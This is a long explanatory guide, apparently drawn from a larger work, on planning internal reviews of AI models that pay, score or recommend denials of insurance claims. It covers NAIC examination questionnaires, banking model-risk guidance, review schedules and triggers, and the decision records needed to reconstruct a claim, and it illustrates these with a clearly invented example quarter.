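# Internal review of deployed AI claims models: records, samples, staff knowledge and reported performance

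## What is an internal review of a claims model, and what must it establish?

An internal review of a claims model is a periodic check on how an AI system has handled insurance or benefit claims since it went into use. A *claims model* is any AI system that pays, scores or routes such claims, or recommends decisions on them. It can be a regression formula fitted to old claims or a language model that reads medical records. The *system owner* is the business unit that runs the claims model and answers for its results. The *reviewer* is the person or team inside the organisation, but independent of the system owner, who carries out the review. An *adjuster* is an employee who decides claims, with or without the model's recommendation.

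Organisations also test these systems before launch, usually on past claims. Such tests can't show what adjusters do with a recommendation when forty files are waiting, or how well the model performs after a benefit rule changes, so evidence on both has to come from live decisions.

### What a claims model does in the life of a claim

A claim starts as forms, invoices, photographs or medical records. At intake, a claims model may extract dates, amounts and diagnosis codes and note what is missing. At triage, it sends simple claims down a fast track and harder ones to an adjuster with the right experience. A fraud model scores the claim against patterns such as duplicate bills, and claims with high scores go to an investigator. If these checks find no problem, the system may pay the claim without anyone looking at it. If the claim seems to fall outside the coverage, or the treatment seems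 unnecessary, the system may recommend a denial. Health insurers also run much the same process before treatment, called prior authorization, to decide whether the plan will cover the care.

An error in one step can carry through to later ones. For example, if the intake step misses the last page of a hospital record, triage may pass the file on as complete, and a later step may recommend denial because nothing in the file documents the treatment. The adjuster then receives a recommendation with a reason attached. A reviewer who looked only at the last step would find that its output followed correctly from its input.

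How much the system leaves to a person matters as much as where it acts. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, defines three levels in the August 2026 draft of its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire for examiners (NAIC, 2026). *Automation* involves no human intervention. *Augmentation* means that the system suggests an answer or advises a human, who then decides. *Support* means that it provides information without suggesting a decision or action. The draft treats automation and augmentation systems as having "direct consumer impact" where their output could determine what happens to a consumer, such as whether a claim is denied. Support systems fall outside that definition.

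The line between informing and recommending is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A summary of a claimant's medical file recommends nothing, but if it leaves out the surgeon's letter, the adjuster will probably decide as though the letter did not exist. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, gave the regulators this example in August 2026. According to NAIC's minutes, he put claim summaries for adjusters among the uses where human review must be meaningful, which depends on whether the person has enough information, time and authority to question the output. So a reviewer does better to classify each function by how adjusters use it than by the vendor's label. A single product can automate payments, recommend denials and only provide information for other decisions.

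Imsirovic also sorted systems by technique. Predictive AI scores or classifies, generative AI produces text such as summaries, and agentic AI takes a series of steps towards a goal, which can include actions such as updating a record or issuing a payment. He warned against reading these labels as a ranking of risk, since a plain predictive model that drives denials can do more harm than an agent that answers routine questions. He said that insurers' agentic systems were still mostly in early pilots and in low-stakes roles.

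### How common these systems are

The fullest recent figures on insurers' use of AI come from health insurance. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reported that 92% of the 93 insurers that answered a survey by 16 states used AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, gives the share already using it as 84%.

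For claims adjudication (deciding what to pay), Humphreys gives 62% "in production", compared with 70% for fraud detection and 29% for prior authorization. The memo describes the base as models that insurers have implemented, not as companies, so the figures are better for ranking the areas of work than for estimating how many insurers use AI in each.

In prior authorization for individual health plans, 52 companies reported using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests, and only 9 reported the same for denying them. The low number for denials is only partly reassuring, because a model that approves the easy requests and leaves the rest to people still determines which patients face a possible denial. A reviewer who examined only the systems labelled as denying claims would miss this.

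Other lines of insurance are harder to compare. Humphreys cites 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers as using, planning to use or exploring AI. However, the auto and home surveys excluded generalized linear models, a long-established family of regression formulas, while the health and life surveys counted them. Hilton's *NAIC survey* reports that claims work was the most common use among the 193 auto insurers. The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and the health figures date from May 2025. California may provide newer ones. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state is surveying insurers about their AI use and governance, with answers due on 30 December 2026.

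### An invented quarter

The following example illustrates the reviewer's task with an imaginary insurer and invented figures. The insurer receives 100,000 claims in one quarter.

| Invented quarter | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claims model pays automatically | 80,000 |
| Adjusters decide, with no denial recommendation | 15,000 |
| Claims model recommends denial | 5,000 |
| Of those 5,000: adjusters deny | 4,800 |
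| Of those 5,000: adjusters override the model | 200 |
| Of the 4,800 denied claimants: appeal | 240 |
| Of those 240: win | 120 |

An *override* is an adjuster's decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Here adjusters override 200 of 5,000 denial recommendations, or 4%. The *reversal rate* is the share of appealed denials that end in the claimant's favour, here 120 of 240, or 50%. The *wrong-denial rate* is the share of all denied claims that qualified people would have paid if they had decided the claims afresh. The table does not include this rate. Of the 4,800 denied claimants, 4,560 never appealed, and nobody has looked at their claims a second time.

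The system owner at this invented insurer could truthfully report that the model paid 80% of claims immediately, that adjusters agreed with 96% of its denial recommendations, and that only 0.12% of claims ended in a successful appeal. All three figures could be accurate whether the model gets most of its denials right or a great many of them wrong.

### Monitoring, review and examination

The system owner normally monitors the model continuously, tracking volumes, payment times, override rates and signs of *drift*, a change in the model's performance over time because claims, rules or data have changed. This monitoring is the only check likely to catch a broken data feed on the day it breaks. Its weakness is that the system owner chooses the measures and also answers for the results. Imsirovic told the regulators they could test whether monitoring is real by asking what the company did when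 a measure worsened, for example whether it moved a threshold, restricted the model's use or added human review. He considers a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

Periodic review is slower and more thorough than monitoring a dashboard. At set intervals, the reviewer selects decisions without the system owner's help and checks whether they were right, which a dashboard can rarely show. The reviewer is independent in that they do not run the model and gain nothing from good results. This independence is only partial, because the reviewer and the system owner work for the same employer.

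Regulators examine an insurer from outside and have legal powers to demand documents. Market conduct examinations cover how the insurer treats its customers, and financial examinations cover whether it can meet its obligations. Examiners review the whole company on their own timetable, and a claims model may be one item among dozens. They often start from the findings of the insurer's own monitoring and reviews, so a poor internal review can mislead them too.

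In the health survey, Humphreys found that 59 companies audit their AI models and 25 do not, while 63 test for drift and 25 do not. The summary does not separate audits by an independent team from those by the people who built the model, so 59 is best taken as an upper limit on the number of companies with a review as defined here.

### The four questions

A review has to establish what the system did, whether it was right, whether the human checks worked, and whether anything has changed since the last review.

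To find out what the system did, reviewers must be able to establish, for a particular claim, what information went in, which version of the model ran, what came out and who acted on it. This is why Imsirovic wanted insurers to log an agentic system's actions well enough to reconstruct them. How a decision was reached can matter even when the outcome would have been the same. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, with no individual judgment of medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the parties settled, with a fund to compensate people for improper denials. Some of the bulk denials may well have been correct on the merits, but the alleged breach was in how the company reached them.

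A review must separately establish whether the system's decisions were right, and the hard part is choosing what to compare them with. The standard must be the decision that qualified people reach when they review the claim afresh, applying the policy or benefit rules to the claimant's own facts. Agreement with past decisions is not enough, because those decisions include mistakes. KFF mentions a study of algorithms that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with White patients, because Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less. Such an algorithm can predict cost very accurately and still be wrong about need. A system can wrongly pay claims as well as wrongly deny them. In the invented quarter, the system paid 80,000 claims that no adjuster saw, and wrong payments don't lead to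 appeals.

The review must also examine how staff use the model's recommendations. In the invented quarter, adjusters accepted 96% of denial recommendations. That could be because the recommendations were excellent, or because adjusters had ninety seconds per file and a manager who asked about every override. Imsirovic told the regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a sensible minimum but a low one, because the 200 invented overrides would meet it without proving that adjusters disagree with the model when they should.

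The last question, about change, covers the model's surroundings as well as its version. The mix of claims shifts, legislatures rewrite benefit rules, vendors update their products without much notice, and experienced adjusters leave. Even an unaltered model can behave differently when its surroundings change. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved AI systems' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59%, with no retraining. Cyberattacks are very different from claims, but a language model used for claims can also behave differently when it gets longer files to read, a new prompt or permission to issue payments. An unchanged version number therefore does not show that last year's findings still hold. The reviewer also has to find out whether the system owner fixed the problems found in the previous review.

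### Who requires reviews, and who relies on them

No single US rule requires every insurer or benefit agency to review its claims models. KFF found few federal standards written specifically for AI in claims work, and the rules that do exist are mostly general. ERISA, the law that governs private employers' benefit plans, requires a "full and fair" review of health claims, but no guidance yet explains what this means when AI is involved. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare for older and disabled Americans, plans may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores individual circumstances, and a health professional must review denials based on medical necessity. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, a managed-care plan's denial must come from "an individual" with suitable expertise. None of these provisions mentions periodic review of the model,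 but a plan would struggle to show that it complies without one. The federal government also uses AI itself, through a pilot called WISeR in which AI companies handle some prior authorization decisions for traditional Medicare in six states.

States go further. According to KFF, California requires periodic assessment and revision of AI tools used in utilization review (judging whether care is medically necessary) for accuracy and reliability, Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit automated systems at any time, and Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a denial on grounds of medical necessity. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed bills in 2025 to stop payors from using AI to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Where a law bars AI from denying care, the insurer needs evidence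 that the adjuster actually made the decision, and the third question of the review becomes a legal one.

Almost all of these laws concern medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer denies coverage because the policy excludes the service. ERISA also exempts self-funded employer plans from most state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, has a wider scope because it covers every type of state-regulated insurance and names claims handling among the uses. It is guidance on how existing law applies, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* notes that it is neither a model law nor a regulation. It has force because regulators may ask insurers for information, including on validation, testing, ongoing audits and systems bought from vendors.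 On 1 May 2026, the NAIC listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as adopters (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules or guidance. An October 2026 overview on Mondaq still puts adoption at roughly half the states.

The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, and as of May 2026 KFF considered it unclear whether state protections for claimants would survive. Removing them would eliminate the most explicit duties to review. Insurers would still have to defend individual denials under the ERISA and Medicare rules, which are already federal.

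## How is a periodic review planned?

US rules on AI in claims work mostly require organisations to check their models without specifying how. A reviewer who starts pulling files without a plan soon has to negotiate with the system owner over which claims to read, what counts as an error and whether the result is bad enough to act on. A written plan settles these questions before anyone knows the results.

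### Where the steps come from

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can audit its own AI system in five stages, using ideas from aerospace, medical devices and finance. In *scoping*, the auditors work out what the system is for and whom it could harm. In *mapping*, they find out who built which part, interview those people and start a ranked list of ways the system could fail. In *artifact collection*, they gather the documents that should exist by then, such as descriptions of the training data, and note what is missing. In *testing*, they try to make the system fail in the ways they ranked highest. In *reflection*, they compare the results with the standards they started from, then write a plan for fixing the problems and a final report.

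Raji and colleagues designed this audit for use before launch, when the company can still drop the product. In one of their invented examples, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, they think the company might well stall or cancel the product after the audit. A claims model that already handles thousands of claims a week is harder to drop.

Scoping, mapping and collecting documents need little change, but testing changes a lot. The reviewer can examine thousands of real decisions and how adjusters acted on them, so they no longer have to invent difficult inputs and guess what staff would do with the output. Raji and colleagues warn that people often use a system differently from how its designers imagined, and a review after launch can measure that difference.

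Reflection provides a plan for fixing the system, which is enough before launch because the system hasn't hurt anyone yet. After launch, the plan also has to cover people whose claims the insurer has already wrongly denied. Turning the model off is harder too. In the invented quarter, doing so would send 80,000 automatically paid claims back to adjusters, and some claimants would wait weeks for money they are owed.

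### Which bank guidance is in force

An insurer or benefit agency may want to borrow from the supervisory guidance on model risk that banks have worked with for fifteen years. People usually have in mind SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011, but an insurer whose model policy still cites it is relying on a withdrawn document. The three federal bank regulators rescinded it and issued revised guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The replacement letter is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

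The banking regulators' new guidance on model risk covers much of what a claims review needs. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) lists validation, monitoring, governance and the validation of vendors' products among the guidance's subjects. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for banks, according to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

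A bigger limit for claims work is that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A reviewer can borrow from the guidance for a model that scores claims for fraud, but can at best apply its principles by analogy to a language model that summarises medical files.

Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released in September. The framework contains opening questions, lists of documents to request, examination procedures and a guide to ranking uses by risk, with separate material on agentic and third-party AI. Alabama's examiners will start using it in 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI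 Framework for 2027 Examinations*, though the state's banking department says it is not a mandatory checklist and adds no new requirements. For an internal reviewer, the framework is probably the more useful of the two banking texts because it includes procedures and covers the newer systems.

### Scope

The scope specifies the decisions under review, the period, and the parts of the system that count as the model. Those parts have become harder to define. According to NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told the regulators that a modern AI system may include the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. The scope should cover all of them. Permission to issue payments is becoming more common. Imsirovic cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England in which the number of servers that let AI agents execute payments grew from about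 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

The launch documents are a poor guide to the scope of a review. Imsirovic described a common pattern in which a pilot works, more people start using the tool for more purposes, and the company notices only later that it had not adapted the process around it. So the reviewer should ask what adjusters use the model for now and include any unapproved uses in the scope.

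Raji and colleagues leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit. A company can use Imsirovic's list of what raises the stakes: how important the decision is, how much the system does alone, whether the company can explain its results, how fast the system can change, and how far the insurer depends on a vendor. In the invented quarter, automatic payment scores high on autonomy, but the denial recommendations matter more to the claimant. If the reviewer has time to examine only one of them thoroughly, denials should usually come first, because a wrong denial can leave someone without treatment. The plan should then state that the review will not test the 80,000 automatic payments, because readers of the final report will otherwise assume that it did.

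Dollar thresholds can distort this choice. Version 5.0 of NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, its questionnaire for examiners, defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's finances would change. A fault that wrongly denies a few hundred small claims might never reach that amount. Perhaps for this reason, NAIC counts models with direct consumer impact separately, and an internal plan should too.

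### Criteria fixed before the results

Suppose the example review finds that 6% of denials were wrong. The system owner says that adjusters working alone used to get 8% wrong. The reviewer replies that 6% of 4,800 denials is 288 people in one quarter. Both are correct, so unless they agreed beforehand on a limit for wrong denials, the more senior person will probably decide whether 6% is acceptable.

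Raji and colleagues expected engineers who receive an audit finding to ask what level of performance is acceptable, and noted that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. They also cited surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed, vetted audit method was one of the most effective ways to get companies to respect the result.

A usable criterion has a measure, a standard to compare against, and a limit. For denials, the measure is the wrong-denial rate, and the standard is the *reference decision*, which qualified people reach by deciding a sampled claim afresh. The limit might be 5% overall, but each important group of claims should also have its own limit, since a model can do well on average and badly on, say, stroke patients leaving hospital. The plan must also specify whether the limit applies to the estimated rate or to the top of its margin of error, which depends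 on how many claims the reviewer samples.

Ambiguous cases need rules in advance. For example, if the insurer denied a claim because a surgeon's letter was missing, but never asked for the letter, one could argue either way about whether the denial was wrong. If many denials are like this, the decision could move the wrong-denial rate by several percentage points, and anyone who makes it after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the convenient answer. If the reviewer discovers halfway through that a criterion makes no sense, it's fine to change it, as long as the report gives the result under both versions.

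### Independence

Internal reviewers are only partly independent, and Raji and colleagues warn that an internal audit can become a form of reputation management. But an internal team has access to the data, earlier versions of the system and the staff, while outside auditors can often test only the system's outputs.

The plan can include rules that keep the review independent of the system owner. The reviewer chooses the claims and takes them directly from the claims database, so the system owner cannot filter them. The report goes to a person or group senior to the system owner, such as the board's audit committee. The system owner can add comments to the report but cannot edit the findings.

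Raji and colleagues recommend two practices that don't suit a recurring review: letting auditors write missing documents themselves, and having auditors and engineers draw up the repair plan together. These are harmless and probably helpful in a single audit before launch. In a yearly review, however, the same auditors would have to judge their own documents and their own plan the next year, so the system owner should write both.

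The regulators also ask about independence, but their test is weaker. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) lists whether validation is independent from development among the new questions in the November draft, although Version 5.0 already included this question for systems built in-house, in the narrative form of its governance exhibit. A data analyst in the claims department who did not build the model would pass that test, even if the analyst's bonus depended on the model's savings.

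### How often

Choosing between annual, quarterly and continuous review means weighing staff time against the number of people an undetected fault can reach. The comparison below adds invented staff hours to the invented quarter. A full review takes 500 hours: 300 to read 400 denied claims at 45 minutes each, and 200 for planning, interviews and writing. A short check of 80 claims takes 100 hours. Continuous monitoring takes two hours a week once someone has built it. Suppose a fault starts adding ten wrong denials a week the day after a review.

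| Schedule (all figures invented) | Reviewer hours a year | Longest wait until the next check | Wrong denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review once a year | 500 | 52 weeks | 520 |
| Full review every quarter | 2,000 | 13 weeks | 130 |
| One full review and three short checks a year | 800 | 13 weeks | 130, if the short check finds the fault |
| Continuous monitoring alone | About 100 | None, but it may never detect the fault | No limit |

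The waits leave out the weeks that the review itself takes.

Continuous monitoring takes little effort and can catch large, sudden faults such as a broken data feed, but it can miss smaller ones. The invented model recommends about 385 denials a week, and even if nothing is wrong, that number will vary by about 20 from one week to the next (roughly the square root of 385, if claims arrive independently). Ten more wrong denials a week would be hard to distinguish from that normal variation, so somebody has to read the claims to find them.

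Short checks have a weakness too, because they can miss the fault entirely. After thirteen weeks, the fault accounts for about 2.6% of all denials, so a check of 80 claims would include, on average, two denials caused by the fault. About one such check in eight would include none.

A sensible default for a model that recommends denials seems to be one full review a year, a short check in each of the other quarters, and continuous monitoring. This costs less than half as much as four full reviews. The annual review alone could be enough for a model that only sorts incoming mail. Timing also matters. If benefit rules change every January, a review of October to December will test the model on rules that no longer apply.

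### What should force an early review

Some events should prompt a review before its scheduled date. Imsirovic calls these revalidation triggers and says a company should decide on them in advance. According to Legal 500, NAIC added a question in version 7.0 of the Supplement about which material changes lead to approval, revalidation or closer monitoring, along with a list of examples.

The easiest triggers to write down are changes to the system, such as a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a new data source, a new permission or a new benefit rule. Vendors' updates are harder to catch because, as Imsirovic noted, the right to advance notice depends on the contract and can be hard to obtain. If the insurer has no such right, the reviewer can run a fixed set of old claims through the model every month and check whether the answers change.

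A change in results can also trigger a review, since it may reveal a problem nobody knew about. The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care, meaning the nursing-home, rehabilitation and similar care that patients need after hospital, shows how this might work. According to *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage insurers by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the company denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process.

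Suppose the company had a rule that any type of care whose denial rate rose by a quarter within a year would get an early review. The 2021 rate, about 50% higher than the year before, would have triggered an early review, and a reviewer could have been reading files before the rate rose to 22.7%.

A threshold of 50% a year would never have triggered a review, because the yearly rises were 49.5% and 39%, even though the rate more than doubled over the two years. Comparing each year only with the one before can miss a steady rise. It's safer to compare the current rate with the rate at the last full review, and to keep that baseline until the next one.

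The trigger also has to apply to each type of care separately. If post-acute care made up 2% of an insurer's requests (an invented share), an increase in the post-acute denial rate from 10.9% to 22.7% would raise the insurer's overall rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

A higher denial rate should trigger a review but not, by itself, shut the model down, because it doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. The requests may have changed, or the earlier approvals may have been too generous. Override rates, complaints and reversal rates can also trigger a review, and a sudden fall in overrides deserves as much attention as a rise.

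### The information request

Once the scope is settled, the reviewer asks the system owner for information, and the NAIC Supplement is a good model for this request. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, some within examinations they had already planned and others as a separate questionnaire. Version 5.0 has four parts, and examiners can use as many as they need.

In Exhibit A, the insurer states how many AI systems it uses in each area of the business, including claims, utilization review and fraud, and how many of them are recent. It then counts the models with direct consumer impact and those with material financial impact, and divides each count into generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and everything else. In a second part, the insurer lists the name, use and risk level of each model.

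Exhibit B covers governance and has a narrative version and a checklist version. For systems that affect consumers directly, the narrative version includes questions on whether a human is involved, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is especially useful for claims work, because a human check provides little protection if half the people who did it have left. In the checklist version, the insurer must give a document name and page number for each answer.

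In Exhibit D, the insurer goes through 25 types of data, including medical information, income, job history, social media and voice analysis, and states how the model uses each type and whether it comes from a third party.

Exhibit C is the closest to what an internal reviewer needs. It has 15 fields for each high-risk model:

| Subject | Fields in Exhibit C, version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| What the model is | 1. Name and version number; 2. use cases and purpose; 3. type (generalized linear model, generative or agentic AI, other); 4. date of implementation |
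| Who controls it | 5. Who developed it, including any vendor; 6. whether the company bought it or had it made, and whether it can modify it |
| What could go wrong | 7. Risk classification; 8. risks to consumers; 9. limitations, such as inputs unlike the training data |
| How it enters decisions | 10. Whether it automates, augments or supports |
| How the company checks it | 11. Testing of outputs, validation before launch and ongoing monitoring; 12. date of the last test |
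| Wider effects | 13. Effect on financial statements, risk assessment or controls; 14. review for legal compliance; 15. regulatory or legal action over its use |

Some of the short fields can reveal problems with testing or repairs. If the last test (field 12) is older than the version now running (field 1), the test results are for an earlier version. If the company can't modify the model (field 6), any repair will depend on the vendor.

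Exhibit C has no field for how many claims the model handled, how often adjusters overrode it or what changed since the last review. The insurer also sets its own criteria for "high-risk", so a system owner could keep a denial model out of the exhibit by rating it as moderate. An internal reviewer should therefore request the same 15 fields for every model in scope, add the volumes, overrides and changes, and ask for the complete list of decisions to sample from.

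### What version 7.0 changed, and what insurers objected to

Version 7.0 appeared in November, after version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters. Its most useful addition for a reviewer is guidance on human review. According to Legal 500, examiners should consider whether the person has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, whether that person is qualified to judge the tool, and whether the design of the process supports effective oversight. Override and escalation rates can help show that the process works but aren't enough on their own, as the 4% override rate in the invented quarter illustrates.

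Insurers objected to the size of the questionnaire from early on. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to start with Exhibit A alone, delete Exhibit D and keep the pilot voluntary. By July 2026, it was also asking them to clarify definitions and exclude predictive models with transparent structures, according to its letter in the NAIC papers.

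The insurers got much of what they asked for. Version 5.0 added a definition of "AI model" and removed legal and compliance work from the list in Exhibit A. In version 7.0, Exhibit D remains but covers only data used in high-risk models. Exhibit C no longer has a separate question on agentic AI or a question on testing for proxy relationships, where a harmless-looking variable stands in for something like race. Examiners may now exclude some or all transparent predictive models from the whole Supplement.

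They did not get an automatic exclusion for those models, and the examiner still decides whether to exclude them. The questions about staff using AI tools without approval also stayed, as did a definition of adverse consumer impact that can include lawful actions.

An internal reviewer shouldn't copy all of the concessions. The review should include simple models. The argument for excluding them is that regulators already see them in rate filings, but those filings are about prices and would not normally include a formula that scores claims for fraud. The review should also include proxy testing, because some algorithms have treated patients' past costs as a measure of their medical need. The objection about duplicate requests is more persuasive. If the system owner already keeps a good inventory, the reviewer should use it and spend the saved time on claims.

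The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at NAIC's autumn meeting, held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). Whether regulators adopted it there is unconfirmed. Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a future step. For now, it is safest to treat version 7.0 as a late draft.

### What counts as a good answer

Even when a system owner fills in every field, the answers may prove very little. Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He also said that most of what insurers tell him about governance comes in conversation, and that he has seen little documentation. His remarks are one analyst's view and not part of AM Best's rating criteria, but a reviewer can easily turn them into requests.

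He named four areas in which a company should be able to show more than a policy. Its inventory should show which decisions each system touches and how much the system can do alone. Its validation records should show what happened before launch and what the company did when monitoring later found a problem. For human oversight, the company needs a real case in which someone stepped in. For vendor and agentic systems, it should be able to see a change, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version.

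The evidence on monitoring is the most informative. The reviewer can apply Imsirovic's test of whether a dashboard ever changes anything by asking what happened after each of the last three times a measure worsened. An honest system owner may have no examples because the model has been stable. In that case, the reviewer can feed a known fault into a test copy and see whether the alarm goes off and anyone responds.

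Generative and agentic systems need other evidence. For a model that summarises claims, Imsirovic would look for closer human review of the outputs that matter more, and new tests after a vendor's update. For an agent, he wants tested permissions, logged actions, a way to shut the process down and return it to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it. The reviewer should ask for a demonstration of the shutdown, preferably when the workload is low.

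Similarly, under Version 7.0 of the Supplement, examiners request supporting material along with answers to their questions, so that they can check what management tells them. Legal 500 reports that the working group declined to add formal evidence standards some commenters had proposed, and pointed examiners to its existing handbooks on when a verbal answer is enough. An internal plan can be stricter and treat any claim the system owner makes about testing, overrides or repairs as unproven until the reviewer has seen a record of it.

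### What each finding will lead to

The last part of the plan sets out what will be done after each possible result, who will do it and by when. These actions are agreed before the results are known because a system owner who agreed in March to restrict the model if the wrong-denial rate exceeds 5% will find it awkward to object in June if the review finds a higher rate.

If the rate is over the limit, the model should stop recommending denials for the affected type of claim until someone has fixed and retested the model. Adjusters can keep deciding those claims without a recommendation. If the rate is only slightly over the limit, the plan might let the model continue while a second adjuster checks every denial.

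The plan should also say what will be done for people whose claims have already been denied. Suppose the invented reviewer reads 400 of the 4,800 denied claims and finds 24 (6%) wrong. The estimate for the quarter is then 288 wrong denials, but the reviewer can name only 24 of the claimants. Correcting only those 24 would leave about 264 people without money they were owed. The plan should therefore require the system owner to find out what the wrong denials have in common and reopen every claim that fits the pattern, back to the date the fault began, even if that is before the review period.

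If the reviewer cannot tell which version of the model handled a claim, or what the adjuster saw, that claim should count as a record-keeping failure. The reviewer should not quietly replace it with a better-documented one, because the badly documented claims may also be the badly decided ones.

If the review finds that the recommendations are good but adjusters approve them without opening the file, the remedy is more time per claim or a different workload target, not retraining the model. A manager above the system owner may have to authorize that change, so the plan should name that manager.

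If a review finds no problems, the model stays in use, the date of the next review does not change, and the current denial rates become the baseline for the early-review triggers. The reviewer also lists any repairs still outstanding from the last review, with their original deadlines, so that a problem cannot stay open for years because each review was about something else.

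## What records are needed to reconstruct a decision?

Reviewers need a definition of a well-documented claim before they can count a badly documented one as a failure. The *decision record* is everything the organisation stores about one decision: the inputs, the model version, the output, what the adjuster did and what happened afterwards. The *audit trail* puts those records in time order and adds every change to the system, so that a reviewer can reconstruct past events.

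Most organisations already store many of the necessary records, but in different places. The software that runs the model logs the model's version and score, the rules engine logs which rules applied, and the claims system logs who closed the file. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combined the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human oversight in a single record. Solozobov, an independent researcher, proposes a format with six groups of fields that does this. The format grew out of work on fraud detection and was assessed only on paper, not in a working company, so a claims reviewer should treat it as a checklist rather than a proven design.

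Reviewers can test whether a checklist of records is long enough by first writing down the questions the records must answer. Chernov (2026) did this in *Brain API* for a prototype that chooses how to carry out a request. A record that included the rejected options and the rules behind each rejection was enough to answer all six audit questions, while a standard log of what the system had admitted or refused was enough to answer two. The method is easy to copy, but the scores prove little because Chernov both wrote the questions and designed the fuller record.

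### One complete record

The table applies it to one of the insurer's claims from the invented quarter, for 14 days of inpatient rehabilitation after a hip fracture.

| Field | Entry (all invented) | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Claim form; therapist's notes; hospital discharge summary (6 pages received, 5 read); a code that identifies the exact contents of each file | What information the claims model had, and what it lacked |
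| Versions | Intake tool 2.9; claims model 4.2; benefit rules of 1 April | Which system ran, and whether it applied the rules in force |
| Score and threshold | Score 0.83; the model recommends denial at 0.80 or above | How close the case was, and whether another threshold would have changed the result |
| Output | Deny: "no documented need for daily therapy" | What the model recommended, and on what ground |
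| Adjuster's screen | Recommendation, reason and four-line summary; no warning about the unread page; link to the full file, not opened | What the adjuster knew, and could have known |
| Time | 12 May, opened 10:14:05, decided 10:15:35 | How long the adjuster had the claim open |
| Action and reason | Adjuster 31 denies; "not medically necessary"; no override | Who decided, and why |
| Notice | Letter of 13 May: "not medically necessary", with the appeal deadline | What the claimant learned, and whether it matches the adjuster's reason |
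| Later events | Appeal of 9 June encloses page 6; a second adjuster approves payment on 24 June | Whether the decision stood, and whether the insurer corrected it |

With all nine entries, a reviewer can trace the mistake. Page 6 was the surgeon's order for daily therapy. The hospital sent it, but the intake tool skipped it. The model recommended denial because it found no such order, and the adjuster, whose screen didn't show that a page was missing, agreed after ninety seconds. The insurer's main repair should be to the intake tool, but it should also look for other claims with skipped pages.

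Organisations often log a model's score but not the threshold applied to it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk, just under a review threshold of 0.75, and goes through. If the payment later proves fraudulent, the investigator has to determine whether the model scored it wrongly or somebody set the threshold too high for that type of payment. Different people are usually responsible for these mistakes, since data scientists maintain the model while business or compliance staff set the rules.

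Solozobov's format has no dedicated field for the adjuster's screen or for the letter. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) provides the case for recording both. It treats a decision as a process that starts when an organisation commissions a system and continues through the effects on the person concerned. It recommends that the organisation record what information the system shows its users, how the organisation communicates the decision, and which actions follow.

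The format also has a gap when adjusters agree with the model. When a person overrides a model, Solozobov's format requires the original output, the new one, the time, the person's identity and a reason. None of these is compulsory if the organisation logs the event as a model decision without an override. In the invented quarter, the organisation would have good records of the 200 overrides but possibly no record of who approved the other 4,800 denials. It can avoid this by logging the model's recommendation and the adjuster's decision as two linked events, because the format always requires a name and a reason for a decision made by a person.

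### The same record with fields missing

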